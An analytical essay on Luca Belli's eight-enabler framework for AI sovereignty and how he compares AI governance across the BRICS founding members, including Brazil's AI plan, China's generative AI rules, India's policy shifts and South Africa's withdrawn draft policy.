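# Luca Belli's comparison of AI governance in the BRICS countries

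## Belli's framework: AI sovereignty and its eight enablers

Luca Belli is a professor of digital governance and regulation at the law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, where he directs the Center for Technology and Society. He also directs CyberBRICS, a research project on the digital policies of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. To compare how these countries govern AI, he uses a list of eight things he thinks a country must develop and govern together if it wants control over the AI it uses. He calls them the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers, or KASE.

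Belli has a doctorate in public law from Paris, and The Conversation's *Luca Belli* profile records earlier work for the Council of Europe's internet governance unit and the Internet Society. His project biography, CyberBRICS's *Luca Belli*, lists a seat on the Brazilian Presidency's National Cybersecurity Committee, so he has had a part in some of the policy he assesses. (The data scientist of the same name, known for work on Twitter's algorithms, is someone else.)

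The economist Jim O'Neill coined "BRICs" at Goldman Sachs in 2001 as a label for the emerging economies with the strongest growth prospects, and their governments later turned the group into a forum for coordinating policy. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia followed. Saudi Arabia's position is unclear. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, lists it among the new members on one page and calls its membership pending on another.

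CyberBRICS started in 2018 and works with partners in the other four founding countries, including the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Fudan University in Shanghai and Research ICT Africa. It first studied cybersecurity and data governance, then digital transformation and digital sovereignty, and then AI. Belli (2024), in *BRICS countries and AI sovereignty*, presents the AI research as a continuation of the earlier work. Companies whose systems operate across borders already set the terms on which people, firms and even states deal with one another. Belli calls this power "private sovereignty", and AI extends it.

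### The definition, and who coined the term

The May 2023 version of *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil* (Belli, 2023) defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop" AI systems while keeping control, agency and self-determination over them. In a revision of the paper, Belli (2023) changed the verbs to "understand, develop and regulate", the wording he has mostly used since. This added regulation to the definition, although the paper's main point is that regulation is only one of the things a country needs.

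Two years later Belli wrote that he had coined the concept in 2023, but the term is older. *Harnessing artificial intelligence*, a 2019 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, discusses whether Europe "can or should aim for AI sovereignty" and quotes Emmanuel Macron on recreating "a European sovereignty in AI". It also has a short list of ingredients, namely talent, data and hardware, with regulation as a fourth that Europe should add. Belli can fairly claim his particular definition and the longer list. In his 2023 paper he said only that the concept had no universal definition and that he was proposing one.

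### The eight enablers, tried on Brazil

Belli first applied the list to Brazil, and the Brazilian case makes the enablers easier to grasp than the general descriptions do.

Belli begins with data. Developers need large, varied and reliable datasets to train models, and a state needs some control over how companies collect, store, process and export that data. Brazil has a modern data protection law, the LGPD, but in 2023 Belli judged its enforcement "very embryonic", especially for generative AI.

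The next enabler is software and models. A country that writes its own software better understands what it runs and can build its own norms into it. Brazil's first Lula government made free and open software a strategic aim in 2003, but the Temer government dropped the policy in 2016, and public bodies turned to foreign suppliers. Belli also faults Brazil for never creating steady demand for domestic software. China did so through public procurement, and India did so through the India Stack, its shared digital systems for identity and payments.

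Computing capacity means the specialised chips, servers and data centres that large models require. Belli adds that cloud services contribute to sovereignty only if their providers comply with national law. As a counterexample, he cites two large American companies that offered online education platforms in Brazil without even mentioning how they complied with the LGPD. In 2023 the new Lula government revived a support programme for semiconductors and suspended the sale of Ceitec, which Belli describes as Latin America's only semiconductor producer. But Brazil still imports all the semiconductors and graphics processors at the core of its supercomputers and data centres, as Lambauer (2025) notes in *Soberana AI*, a commentary from the law firm KLA.

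Belli defines meaningful connectivity as internet access that is reliable, fast enough, affordable and available to everyone. Brazil's connected population doubled in a decade, but he thinks this figure is misleading because more than 70 per cent of connected Brazilians, and around 85 per cent of those on low incomes, mainly use the few apps that mobile operators exempt from data charges, a practice known as zero-rating. At a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, he estimated that only 22 per cent of Brazil's population had meaningful connectivity, which he defined there as stable and fast enough access, on an appropriate device, with enough data. Digital Watch's *WS #43 States and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) summarises the session.

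Brazil does well on electric power. Belli says renewables, mainly hydropower, cover 70 to 80 per cent of its annual energy needs, and he ranks Brazil among the countries best placed to host AI infrastructure. Dry years and poor planning could still make that power expensive.

Digital literacy supplies both engineers and a public that can use AI critically and avoid security mistakes. Brazil adopted a national policy for digital education in 2023. Belli criticizes it for treating literacy as a matter for schoolchildren, when hardly any adults have been taught these skills and theirs are the jobs AI may change first.

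Cybersecurity is on the list because attackers can target AI systems or use them. When Belli wrote, Brazil had separate rules for telecoms, banking, electricity and personal data, but no general cybersecurity law and no national cybersecurity agency.

In 2023, Belli called the eighth enabler "an appropriate regulatory framework". By 2025, he called it the management of AI-related risks and argued that risk-based regulation alone is insufficient. He worried that the flexible terms in Brazil's AI bill would mean little until someone specified them, and Brazil's experience with data protection made him doubt that a regulator would.

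Belli maintains that all eight enablers are equally important and that neglecting one creates vulnerabilities in the whole "AI Sovereignty Stack". His best example is zero-rating. Users spend their time inside the exempted apps, typically the dominant social media platforms, so the platforms' owners collect the data and other businesses struggle to assemble the data sets they would need to train models. A weakness in connectivity thus leads to a weakness in data and then in models. This is a good argument that the enablers are interdependent, but it does not establish that they matter equally, and Belli offers no separate argument for that.

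### Where Brazil's money goes

In July 2024 the Brazilian government launched an AI plan worth R$23.03 billion (roughly US$4 billion) through 2028. In *Digital sovereignty and AI governance*, Santos Júnior (2026) compares the plan with Belli's eight enablers, using a mapping by the CyberBRICS contributors Germano Johansson Neto, Viviane Farias da Costa and Walter Britto Gaspar. Close to half of the plan's structural investment goes to algorithms, about 20 per cent each to data and computing capacity, 11 per cent to education, 2 per cent to electricity and 1 per cent to cybersecurity. Connectivity and regulation have no dedicated structural allocation.

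By Belli's standard, the lack of money for connectivity is a serious fault, because that is where his own figures for Brazil look worst. When he raised the 22 per cent estimate at the 2024 session, Renata Mielli, who was presenting Brazil's plans, cited R$23 billion of investment in digital infrastructure and AI. The sum suggests that this is the AI plan's money. If so, the mapping gives little reason to expect much of it to improve ordinary users' access.

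Santos Júnior views the same distribution more favourably, arguing that investment in the most capital-intensive layers pays off only if a country can rely on getting the complementary inputs, which a dependent country cannot. Spending on algorithms and data, where Brazil already has scientific capacity, may therefore be a rational response to constraint. If so, the claim that "all eight are equally important" is poor advice for a finance ministry, even if it correctly describes what full sovereignty would take.

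By December 2025 the government had secured only R$6.47 billion of the announced total, mostly as credit through the public financing agencies Finep and BNDES, and 25 of the plan's 54 actions had produced deliverables. The Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024, but in mid-2026 it was still before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies.

### The 2026 revision

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli (2026) keeps eight layers but changes several. Minerals are added to energy, because a country needs both to build digital infrastructure. Digital literacy becomes "humanware", which covers a society's cognitive resilience as well as its skills (the essay's opening list has "education and research" in the same place). Risk management becomes AI safety frameworks, meaning standards that keep models robust,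 predictable and in line with domestic rules. This last change seems substantive, because the 2023 version was mainly about law and ethics, whereas the new one depends on having people who can test a model.

The larger addition is a set of three "pillars" that apply to every layer. Agency is the capacity to make one's own choices while depending on others. It includes understanding AI systems, obtaining technology on fair terms, adapting it to local languages and needs, and influencing global standards. Interoperability makes agency practical, because common standards and portable data make it easier to leave a supplier. Belli adds that this helps only where another supplier exists, so he pairs interoperability with industrial policy. Openness, as in open-source code, lowers barriers to entry. He is wary of it too, because dominant firms can absorb open components into their own products,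 and a state without people who can modify or audit open software still depends on whoever wrote it.

For data, the pillars mean well-curated local datasets, shared standards, and public-interest institutions to look after the data. For hardware, Belli now asks only that a country secure a strategic position in the global supply chain rather than make everything itself.

### "Sovereign AI" as a product

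Belli developed the three pillars partly in response to what he calls "sovereignty-washing". He writes that technology companies took up the term "AI sovereignty" to sell their products after he and his colleagues presented a volume on the subject at the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023. He accuses the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud and software company Oracle in particular of suggesting that a government can become sovereign just by buying from them.

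The passages he quotes support this better for Oracle than for Nvidia. Oracle invites customers to "achieve AI sovereignty" through its own cloud. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, which is close to Belli's list, and then advertises its help in building that capability. The timing also doesn't show that either company took the idea from him. His underlying suspicion has support from *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, in which Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) find that such products often change how a customer depends on the large vendors without ending that dependence, and that most alternatives from smaller firms also rely on foreign technology.

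Belli proposes three questions for judging a project that carries the label. Does the project leave the country freer to decide for itself? Does it reduce lock-in, meaning the cost and difficulty of changing supplier? And does it keep systems open without exposing them to new threats?

Applying the questions to Brazil's planned sovereign cloud gives a mixed result. Lambauer describes a government plan to move confidential public data to infrastructure controlled by the public bodies Serpro and Dataprev, with the state holding the encryption keys. This would give the state more control over the data. But the proposal may also involve contracting foreign cloud providers, which Santos Júnior reports as an internal tension. Whether the plan reduces lock-in will depend on how easily the government could move its systems elsewhere, which depends more on contract terms than on who owns the facilities.

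### Is AI sovereignty an illusion?

Several critics think AI sovereignty is the wrong aim. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that control over AI development "was always an illusion" in such a specialised industry, and that governments are on course to spend more than $1 trillion pursuing it by 2030. The consultancy BCG warns that a country that builds everything around today's large language models could be left with huge sunk costs if the technology changes direction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that countries with little AI capability cannot realistically train their own frontier models, and that the gap is more likely to widen than close.

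Belli concedes most of this. He calls self-sufficiency a "logistical impossibility for most countries", and in 2023 he had already denied advocating autarky and acknowledged that a full stack might be out of reach for some states. He replies that sovereignty means agency under constraint. A state has it if it can still switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology and take part in making the rules, even when it owns few of the layers. He wants countries that are too small to do this alone to pool resources.

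Put this way, Belli's position is close to that of analysts who prefer a different term. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies layer by layer and diversify suppliers. Belli keeps the word "sovereignty" because he thinks abandoning it would mean ignoring legitimate concerns about dependency, control and who gets the value.

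A harder problem for Belli is that a dependent country's freedom to choose its suppliers may not be worth much under pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* warns that partial control can give governments a false sense of security, because the vendors keep the strategic leverage. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, users outside the United States lost access to the most capable models in June 2026. A government free to switch between two American suppliers gains nothing from that freedom if both fall under the same restriction. It needs a fallback that it can run itself. The domestic computing capacity and locally adapted models in Belli's layers would help provide one, but none of his three questions directly covers whether anything keeps working once foreign access ends.

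### A checklist without a scale

Belli calls for metrics and audits in his 2026 essay but supplies none. He does not say what share of a population must have meaningful connectivity, how much computing capacity is enough, or how to weigh strength in one layer against weakness in another. KASE is a checklist of conditions, and whoever applies it has to judge how well a country meets them.

Belli proposes neither a total score for AI sovereignty nor separate indicators for each enabler. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a literature review, argues that a single number would obscure the differences between the claims governments make in the name of sovereignty. Separate indicators would avoid that objection. *Sovereign AI* (2025), by contrast, treats sovereignty as a continuum and defines a weighted index for it.

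The CyberBRICS mapping of Brazil's plan is probably the closest the framework has come to a measurement, and it measures planned spending. Santos Júnior distinguishes between the sovereignty a government declares, the sovereignty it funds and the sovereignty it exercises, and the mapping covers only what is funded. He also objects that a list of requirements cannot explain why a state attends to some enablers and neglects others. Explaining that requires looking at the state's politics and its position in the AI industry, neither of which is among the eight enablers.

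## How Belli compares China, India and South Africa

Belli's main comparison of the five founding members is his 2025 paper on the BRICS experience, written for the Chinese Journal of Cyberspace and presented at the World Internet Conference that November. He gives each country a page or less, and calls Brazil development-oriented, Russia securitised, India promising but fragmented, China dual-track and South Africa hybrid. He does not go through the eight enablers for each country, as he did for Brazil in 2023. He relies on other researchers for most of the detail, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well he has read their work.

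Several of the researchers Belli draws on are connected to his project. For China he uses Ma (2024), *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, and for India Vipra (2025), *Towards AI sovereignty*. Ma and Vipra both held CyberBRICS fellowships from FGV, and their papers start from Belli's definition of AI sovereignty. This makes the case studies easier to compare, but it also means they aren't independent tests of his framework.

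### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, were the first binding rules anywhere aimed specifically at generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China, but not to laboratories doing research or companies using a model only in their own operations.

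Providers must obtain their training data and underlying models lawfully, respect intellectual property and personal data, and work to make the training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the CAC. The registration covers the algorithm's type, its field of use and the provider's own assessment of it. The provider has ten days to report any change.

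The content rules are the most demanding part of the Measures. Earlier Chinese rules mostly distinguished content producers from the platforms that carry their content, but the Measures treat the provider of a generative service as the producer of what its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report the incident. It must also label generated images and videos, handle complaints and act against users who break the law. The Measures contain no appeal procedure for users who lose access as a result.

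The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter. It also covered services not open to the public, and it gave providers three months to fine-tune a model after finding unlawful output. After a month of public comment, the regulators exempted non-public uses and dropped the deadline but kept the duty to retrain. The final text also puts more weight on developing the industry. Article 3 calls for a "tolerant and prudent" approach, which Ma contrasts with the more interventionist EU rules.

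Since then, China has continued to write separate rules for particular kinds of service. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued provisional measures on human-like AI companions, which a University of Cologne blog describes as the first national rules of their kind. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and they treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk. A general AI law has also been under discussion. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that representatives from the National People's Congress proposed one in June 2025 that would classify risks and set legal duties across an AI system's life cycle.

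### Two meanings of "dual-track"

Belli describes China's approach as dual-track, combining strong regulation of content, cybersecurity, algorithmic transparency and data protection with industrial support through research funding, AI pilot zones and national computing hubs. He thinks the state imposes controls before a service reaches the public out of concern for political and social stability. He credits the combination of regulation and industrial support with making China less dependent on foreign companies.

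The Interim Measures fit the first track well, but Belli never names them in the comparative paper. Belli and Gaspar's edited volume (2023), *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, does have a chapter by Wayne Wei Wang and Yue Zhu on accountability for generative AI in China. Belli cites a later work by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) for the control track. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* describes a fragmented set of laws, technical standards and sector rules, and its case studies on autonomous driving and financial AI trace local experiments that became national standards.

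Ma also uses the term "dual-track", but for two levels of government. At the centre, the CAC, a party institution that reports directly to Xi Jinping, puts security first, although it also tries to help Chinese firms. Economic regulators, such as the local offices of the industry ministry, run most local AI policy and have little reason to do anything except help firms. Fiscal reforms in 1994 left local governments with more to pay for and a smaller share of the taxes they collected, and local officials win promotion by outperforming other localities. Cities therefore compete for AI firms and researchers. Among the ten leading AI cities Ma surveyed, Shenzhen and Shanghai let researchers hold rights over their findings, and Wuhan offers selected teams 5 million yuan (about US$700,000). The central government then adopts the local policies that seem to work.

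In Ma's account, the CAC pursues restriction and support together, sometimes in the same document, as in Article 3 of the Measures. Ma's explanation is that strict Chinese rules would fall on China's own leading AI firms, whereas strict European rules fall mostly on foreign companies because the dominant AI firms in Europe are American.

Belli and Ma also differ on why the restrictions exist. Belli points to domestic stability, while Ma presents them largely as a response to Europe's influence as a regulator. Part of Ma's evidence is that the AI principles a Chinese expert committee published in June 2019 overlap with EU guidelines from two months earlier. This suggests the committee borrowed some ethical language. But the content duties in the Measures have a much closer precedent in China's own 2020 rules for online platforms, so Belli's explanation seems better for those duties.

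Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, challenges the idea of a strict control track. Zhang argues that the Interim Measures and local AI legislation offer the Chinese public little protection, and that they help the industry by conveying information and coordinating those involved. The missing appeal procedure supports the claim about weak protection. So does the fact that the Measures rely on warnings and corrective orders and do not provide for compensating people harmed by AI services. The content duties are still a real burden on providers, but they protect the state's control over information more than they protect users. Belli's phrase "strong regulatory frameworks" does not capture this distinction.

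### Testing policies locally

In a Portuguese-language article on data governance, *Governança de dados na China*, Belli and Chang (2026) give a fuller account of Chinese policymaking. They describe a practice known as "from point to surface", in which officials try a policy in selected municipalities, evaluate it and then extend it to a province or the whole country. Their examples include the social credit system and pilot zones for e-commerce and cloud computing. The central government sets long-term goals, and local governments compete to meet them with tax cuts, subsidies and cheap loans. Belli and Chang call the approach essentially scientific and write that it allows only initiatives proven to work to become institutionalised.

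This seems too generous. Ma describes local governments rushing to produce their own large language models after ChatGPT's release, including some with no advantage in the field. Henan, an agricultural province without a leading technology firm, adopted a plan in October 2024 to build the capacity to train such models by 2026. Ma expects the costs to cancel out any gains. Local governments tend to invest in the same sectors as their neighbours because Beijing can then compare their performance more easily, so competition can spread a poor investment before anyone has evaluated it.

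Local testing also explains China's industrial policy better than its controls on generative AI. The CAC drafted the Interim Measures, consulted on them and issued them nationally in about three months. Chinese regulators often use provisional rules to try out an approach before writing a more permanent law, as the word "Interim" suggests here, but they tried this one on the whole country at once.

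### India: ambition without a settled policy

India has no general AI law, and its government has changed its position on binding rules several times. In April 2023 the IT ministry told parliament that it did not plan to regulate AI. Three months later the telecoms regulator urgently called for a regulatory framework. In March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory asking significant technology firms to get permission before releasing AI models, then dropped the request fifteen days later after criticism. Vipra argues from this sequence that Indian policy is ambitious and has some good ideas but lacks an overall strategy.

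A 2025 ministry report recommended better enforcement of existing laws, more traceability and transparency for regulators, and a central mechanism to coordinate AI policy. Vipra thought the central mechanism might reduce the changes of direction. In November 2025, the ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines, which are voluntary and do not call for a separate AI law for now.

Belli, crediting Vipra, makes three points about India. The government uses AI for development, for example in agriculture, health and disaster management. Many ministries issue overlapping rules. The state is also rapidly expanding its surveillance technology and its digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment system.

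Unlike Belli's three-part comparison, Vipra's published article sorts the enablers into promising beginnings, areas for improvement and fundamental problems. It lists digital public infrastructure as a ninth enabler, added by CyberBRICS in 2024, but has no separate section on it. Belli's three parts are therefore more his own synthesis than a summary of Vipra's findings.

India has made a promising start on computing capacity. The government set aside around 50 billion rupees (about US$584 million) to subsidise graphics processors for Indian users, and in early 2025 it was preparing a portal to give access to 18,000 of them. It also reimburses up to half the costs of majority Indian-owned companies that design or make chips, but this has achieved less than the government hoped because foreign producers are reluctant to transfer their technology. Connectivity is harder to judge, because India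 has 954 million internet subscribers, but in a survey from 2018 to 2020 only a third of women said they had ever used the internet, compared with more than half of men.

Vipra considers the lack of accountability for algorithms a fundamental problem. Police use facial recognition without a clear legal basis, and gig workers have protested against opaque ratings and arbitrary account blocks. The 2023 data protection law gives people no rights over automated decisions. It also exempts publicly available personal data, so it doesn't stop companies from training models on that data.

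Internet shutdowns are another fundamental problem. They are awkward for a framework about sovereignty because the state undermines one of the enablers by exercising control over its networks. Indian authorities imposed 116 shutdowns in 2023, while Myanmar, in second place, had 37. India has had the most every year since the campaign group Access Now began counting in 2016.

Belli recommends clarifying which institution is responsible for what, adopting enforceable AI rules, and using government purchasing to require models that outsiders can audit and that work with other systems. He cites Vipra for this advice too, but Vipra's published article has no recommendation on procurement. Vipra instead suggests that the government consider taking equity in the companies it subsidises, so that the public shares in any profits, and that it do more to promote competition. Belli's procurement idea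 is still sensible for India, because a government can put conditions in its contracts without waiting for a new law. Tamil Nadu set a small precedent with its 2020 AI policy, which included some requirements for the algorithmic systems the state government buys.

### Joshi's objection: sovereignty for whom?

Divij Joshi, a lawyer and researcher at University College London, wrote a response to KASE in Belli and Gaspar's volume. Joshi finds the framework pragmatic and useful, especially because it treats governance as part of the stack rather than something added later. But Joshi objects that protecting a country's autonomy, though necessary, may not be enough to protect the people in it. Policy debates about sovereignty in India, Brazil and elsewhere mostly concern freedom from foreign interference and pay little attention to democracy, trust or participation.

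In India, for example, the five largest telecoms providers had 98.37 per cent of broadband subscribers in March 2023, and Reliance Jio alone had around 439 million. Jio is an Indian company, so its dominance does not necessarily weaken India's sovereignty in the usual sense, but customers with little choice of provider gain little from Jio being Indian-owned.

Joshi similarly argues that Indian proposals to make more data available for AI could reduce dependence on large foreign companies, but treat information about people as a raw material and give those people little say in how others collect or use it. Joshi also wants fair pay for the workers who label training data, and points to indigenous data sovereignty, in which communities govern data about themselves, as an alternative.

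Belli takes some account of these concerns. He lists data protection among the enablers and describes India's rights protections as "still nascent". But his definition concerns what a country can do and offers no way to judge a policy that strengthens the state or a domestic company but harms citizens. Joshi's questions seem more useful for judging such a policy than another enabler would be.

### South Africa: strong rights, no AI policy

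Belli calls South Africa's approach hybrid because it combines rights-based governance with efforts to promote innovation. He points to the constitution's protection of dignity, equality and freedom, and to the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), as the basis for rights. He also mentions public–private partnerships, research institutions and open data as ways to promote innovation. His source is a chapter by Melody Musoni, a policy officer at the European Centre for Development Policy Management, and Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a South African lawyer who has served on the country's Information Regulator.

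Belli cites the 2025 edition of Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze's chapter. The 2023 version, in Belli and Gaspar, does not use the word "hybrid", and its assessment is more critical than Belli's. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze do give the rights side real support. POPIA prohibits decisions with legal consequences that rely entirely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The Information Regulator has also confronted powerful bodies, issuing enforcement notices against the police, a large pharmacy chain and the justice department, which houses the regulator.

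But they also write that South Africa has no law, regulation or official policy on the ethical use of AI, and that its existing policies focus almost entirely on economic development. Belli says POPIA, by protecting personal data, also gives the country control over how AI systems use that data. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze are less confident, because some AI companies have no legal presence in South Africa and the state has difficulty telling them what to do.

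The other enablers look weaker still. More than 16 million of South Africa's 60 million people had no internet access at the start of 2023, and the ageing electricity network was causing daily power cuts. A 2021 draft policy proposed a state computing centre for public bodies, universities and local businesses, but the centre would need reliable power and connections, which the country was struggling to provide. South Africa also lacked a national cybersecurity strategy. Belli's 2025 summary mentions none of this, and South Africa and China are the only countries for which it lists no weaknesses.

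South Africa's government has since tried to fill the policy gap and failed. It held a national AI summit in April 2024 and released a policy framework that August, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nozulela reports in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026) that Cabinet approved a full draft in March and April 2026. The communications department published it for comment on 10 April. The draft was meant to make South Africa a leader in AI on the continent.

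The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. At least 10 per cent of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing it. Reuters (2026) reported that Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. A notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June, quoted by ITWeb, withdrew the entire draft. Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, describes the next step, a new panel of seven experts from academia, business, law and government.

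Belli wrote before South Africa's 2026 draft AI policy appeared, but its withdrawal affects how well his "hybrid" label fits the country. The rights half remains, because the constitution and POPIA are binding law with or without an AI policy. The innovation half consists mostly of programmes and intentions, and South Africa has lost the document that was meant to bring them together. The episode also suggests that the state lacks capacity. Officials and ministers approved the draft without noticing its invented sources, a failure of the critical AI use that Belli includes under digital literacy.

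### Russia, and where control becomes a problem

Belli presents Russia as the country that puts security first. Drawing on a study by Ignatov and Kerimi, he describes a policy that emphasises strategic autonomy, control of information and military modernisation, with close links between defence and civilian industry. The state mainly funds enterprises and research institutions that serve national interests, and it tightly restricts data flows. Belli warns that this may hold back civilian innovation and international collaboration, which sanctions and export controls have already reduced. He also thinks that liability for harm and consumer protection may be underdeveloped because security law takes priority.

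In *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?* (2025), a separate introduction to the project's research, Belli goes further and cites Russia as an example of how governments can co-opt AI sovereignty for "securitisation and control agendas". He thus concedes that a state can pursue AI sovereignty and use it badly.

Belli says that political stability drives the controls in China as well as in Russia, yet he does not describe China as a case of co-optation, as he does Russia. He may think that China's support for industry makes the difference, since his main complaint about Russia is that security crowds out civilian innovation. But that economic difference doesn't show that Chinese controls on information are any less a "control agenda" than Russian ones, and Belli gives no test for deciding when legitimate regulation becomes one.

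### A ranking of the same five countries

Helder Ferreira Do Vale of the Federal University of Bahia ranks the countries, which Belli does not do. Ferreira Do Vale's index, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), measures how ready each of the five founding BRICS members is to regulate AI. China ranks as the best prepared. Brazil, India and South Africa show promise but have difficulty developing regulation, and Russia is a "clear laggard".

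The ranking is broadly compatible with Belli's descriptions. He also presents China as having the most developed combination of rules and industrial policy, and his doubts about liability and consumer protection in Russia would help explain its last place. A state so interested in control can still come last because the index is about the framework for AI, and Russia can restrict data and direct research through security law without having adopted much of one.

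Ferreira Do Vale assesses readiness to regulate AI, using ethical, economic, governance and temporal factors, and bases the index mainly on a qualitative reading of national laws and AI strategies. Belli is interested in whether a country can understand and develop AI as well as regulate it, so chips, electricity and connectivity matter to him in their own right. A country with an excellent AI law that ran every system on foreign computers would do well on regulatory readiness but poorly by Belli's standard.

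An index has the advantage of applying the same factors to every country. Belli's short portraits emphasise different things, such as fragmentation in India and constitutional values in South Africa, so it is hard to tell whether one country is stronger than another or was just judged on easier criteria. But under a method that relies on laws and strategies, a government can get credit just for what it has written down. India's permission requirement, for example, lasted fifteen days, and South Africa's draft policy sixteen. Belli insists that researchers examine how far official words reflect reality. For these two countries, that would mean looking at what regulators have enforced and what governments have built, as Vipra, and Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze, do in more detail than either comparison.

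## Why Belli opposes copying European or American rules

Belli's first objection to copying European rules is that they cover only one of his eight enablers. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as checks before they reach the market, and imposes few or none on the rest. Belli thinks a country needs rules of this kind, but a government that adopted the Act word for word would still depend on foreign chips, cloud services, models and data. It could order a foreign supplier to stop selling a dangerous system, but might have no domestic system to use instead.

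This shows that copying the Act is not enough, but not that it is a mistake, since a parliament can adopt European rules while the government builds data centres. Belli's main evidence that borrowed rules work badly is the history of data protection law.

Belli objects more directly to an American approach. *AI Regulation in Brazil* (Belli, Gaspar and Curzi, 2022) describes the United States as relying on co-regulation, in which federal agencies set principles and companies put them into practice. Belli thinks this leaves too much to companies that already exercise "private sovereignty". A company that runs a social network or a cloud service decides, through the design of its system, what data it collects, what users can do and which other services can connect to it. Users have to accept these choices much as they accept a law, although no legislature has debated them. If the government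 sets only principles, the company both designs the system and judges whether the design follows them.

### What the data protection laws show

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa all now have a general data protection law. Gaspar and Belli (2025) write in *Building bridges to foster sustainable data flows amongst the BRICS countries* that Russia and South Africa legislated first and drew heavily on the "classic" European model. Brazil, China and India legislated later and had time to add more elements of their own.

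Brazil added a National Council of Data Protection and Privacy, whose 23 members come from government, civil society, research institutions, business and trade unions. The council advises the data protection authority, the ANPD, and can hold public hearings, but it makes no decisions. Brazil already had a model for it in its Internet Steering Committee, which has long brought similar groups together to discuss internet policy.

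India is introducing "consent managers", intermediaries that let people give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their data in one place. They pass on encrypted data without being able to read it. The financial sector already has a version called account aggregators, which move customers' records between institutions with their consent. The law relies partly on software to carry out its rules. Gaspar and Belli find this approach compelling, but note the concern that such a system could oversimplify consent.

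For China, they emphasise "facilitative regulation". Most data protection laws only restrict what companies may do with data, whereas China pairs its restrictions with industrial support. It also groups all the public bodies concerned with a policy area into a single system, called a *xitong*, so that they can coordinate.

The divide between early imitators and later innovators is not clear-cut. Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia since 2015, and Gaspar and Belli call it a "trailblazer" that inspired China and India. South Africa's law is unusual because it protects companies' data as well as people's. The later laws also borrowed a good deal. Brazil's first official draft resembled the Council of Europe's data protection convention and the EU's 1995 directive, and Belli and Chang write that China's 2021 law took inspiration from the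 GDPR, the EU's current regulation. Timing may not be the main reason for the difference either. Gaspar and Belli suggest that China and India are large enough to resist outside pressure over their data laws, an advantage that most countries lack however late they legislate.

The record also does not show that original rules work better than borrowed ones. South Africa took ten years after passing its law to get the regulatory system working, and Gaspar and Belli think the delay damaged the regulator's credibility. They attribute such delays to the difficulty of creating a new regulator amid political disputes over its money, staff and independence, so a home-grown law could run into the same trouble. India's law is one of the most original of the five, but India had not yet set up the board meant to enforce it when they wrote. They also concede that Brazil is much better at consulting people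 about policy than at implementing it.

The data protection laws therefore suggest that countries can adapt borrowed law to their own institutions, which weakens the case for a general rule against copying. Enforcement seems to matter more than where the text came from.

### The lesson for Brazil's AI bill

Belli, Gaspar and Curzi drew much the same lesson for Brazil in 2022. They were writing about Bill 21/2020, which came before the AI bill now in Congress. The Chamber of Deputies had approved that earlier bill in September 2021. It had only ten articles, compared with 85 in the proposed EU AI Act.

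Their most concrete complaint was that the bill contradicted the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. The LGPD prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, whereas the bill only called for developers and operators to "mitigate the possibility" of it. The LGPD also lets people ask what criteria were used in an automated decision that affects their interests. The bill would have limited transparency about such criteria to systems that posed a considerable risk to fundamental rights.

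The bill's general liability rule required victims to prove intent or fault. Belli and colleagues compare this to what Roman lawyers called a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof, because victims may not know that an AI system was involved. However, the final version added strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for consumer cases.

Belli and colleagues also doubted that anyone could enforce the bill. It created no AI regulator and left enforcement to existing agencies, which for personal data meant the ANPD. That agency had existed only since November 2020. Its staff had just grown from 36 to 72, and an unofficial estimate was that two or three of them had a technical background. It had not yet told companies how to explain a decision made by a system with a vast number of variables. They concluded that importing a well-structured framework and creating a dedicated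 agency takes a country only to the "early phase" of regulation.

They also thought that legislators had learned too little before writing the bill. The Collingridge dilemma is that governments know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, but find the technology hard to change once it is widespread. They argued that Brazil was getting the disadvantages of both early and late regulation, because it had made little use of its public consultations and expert bodies and was about to pass a law that would have little effect.

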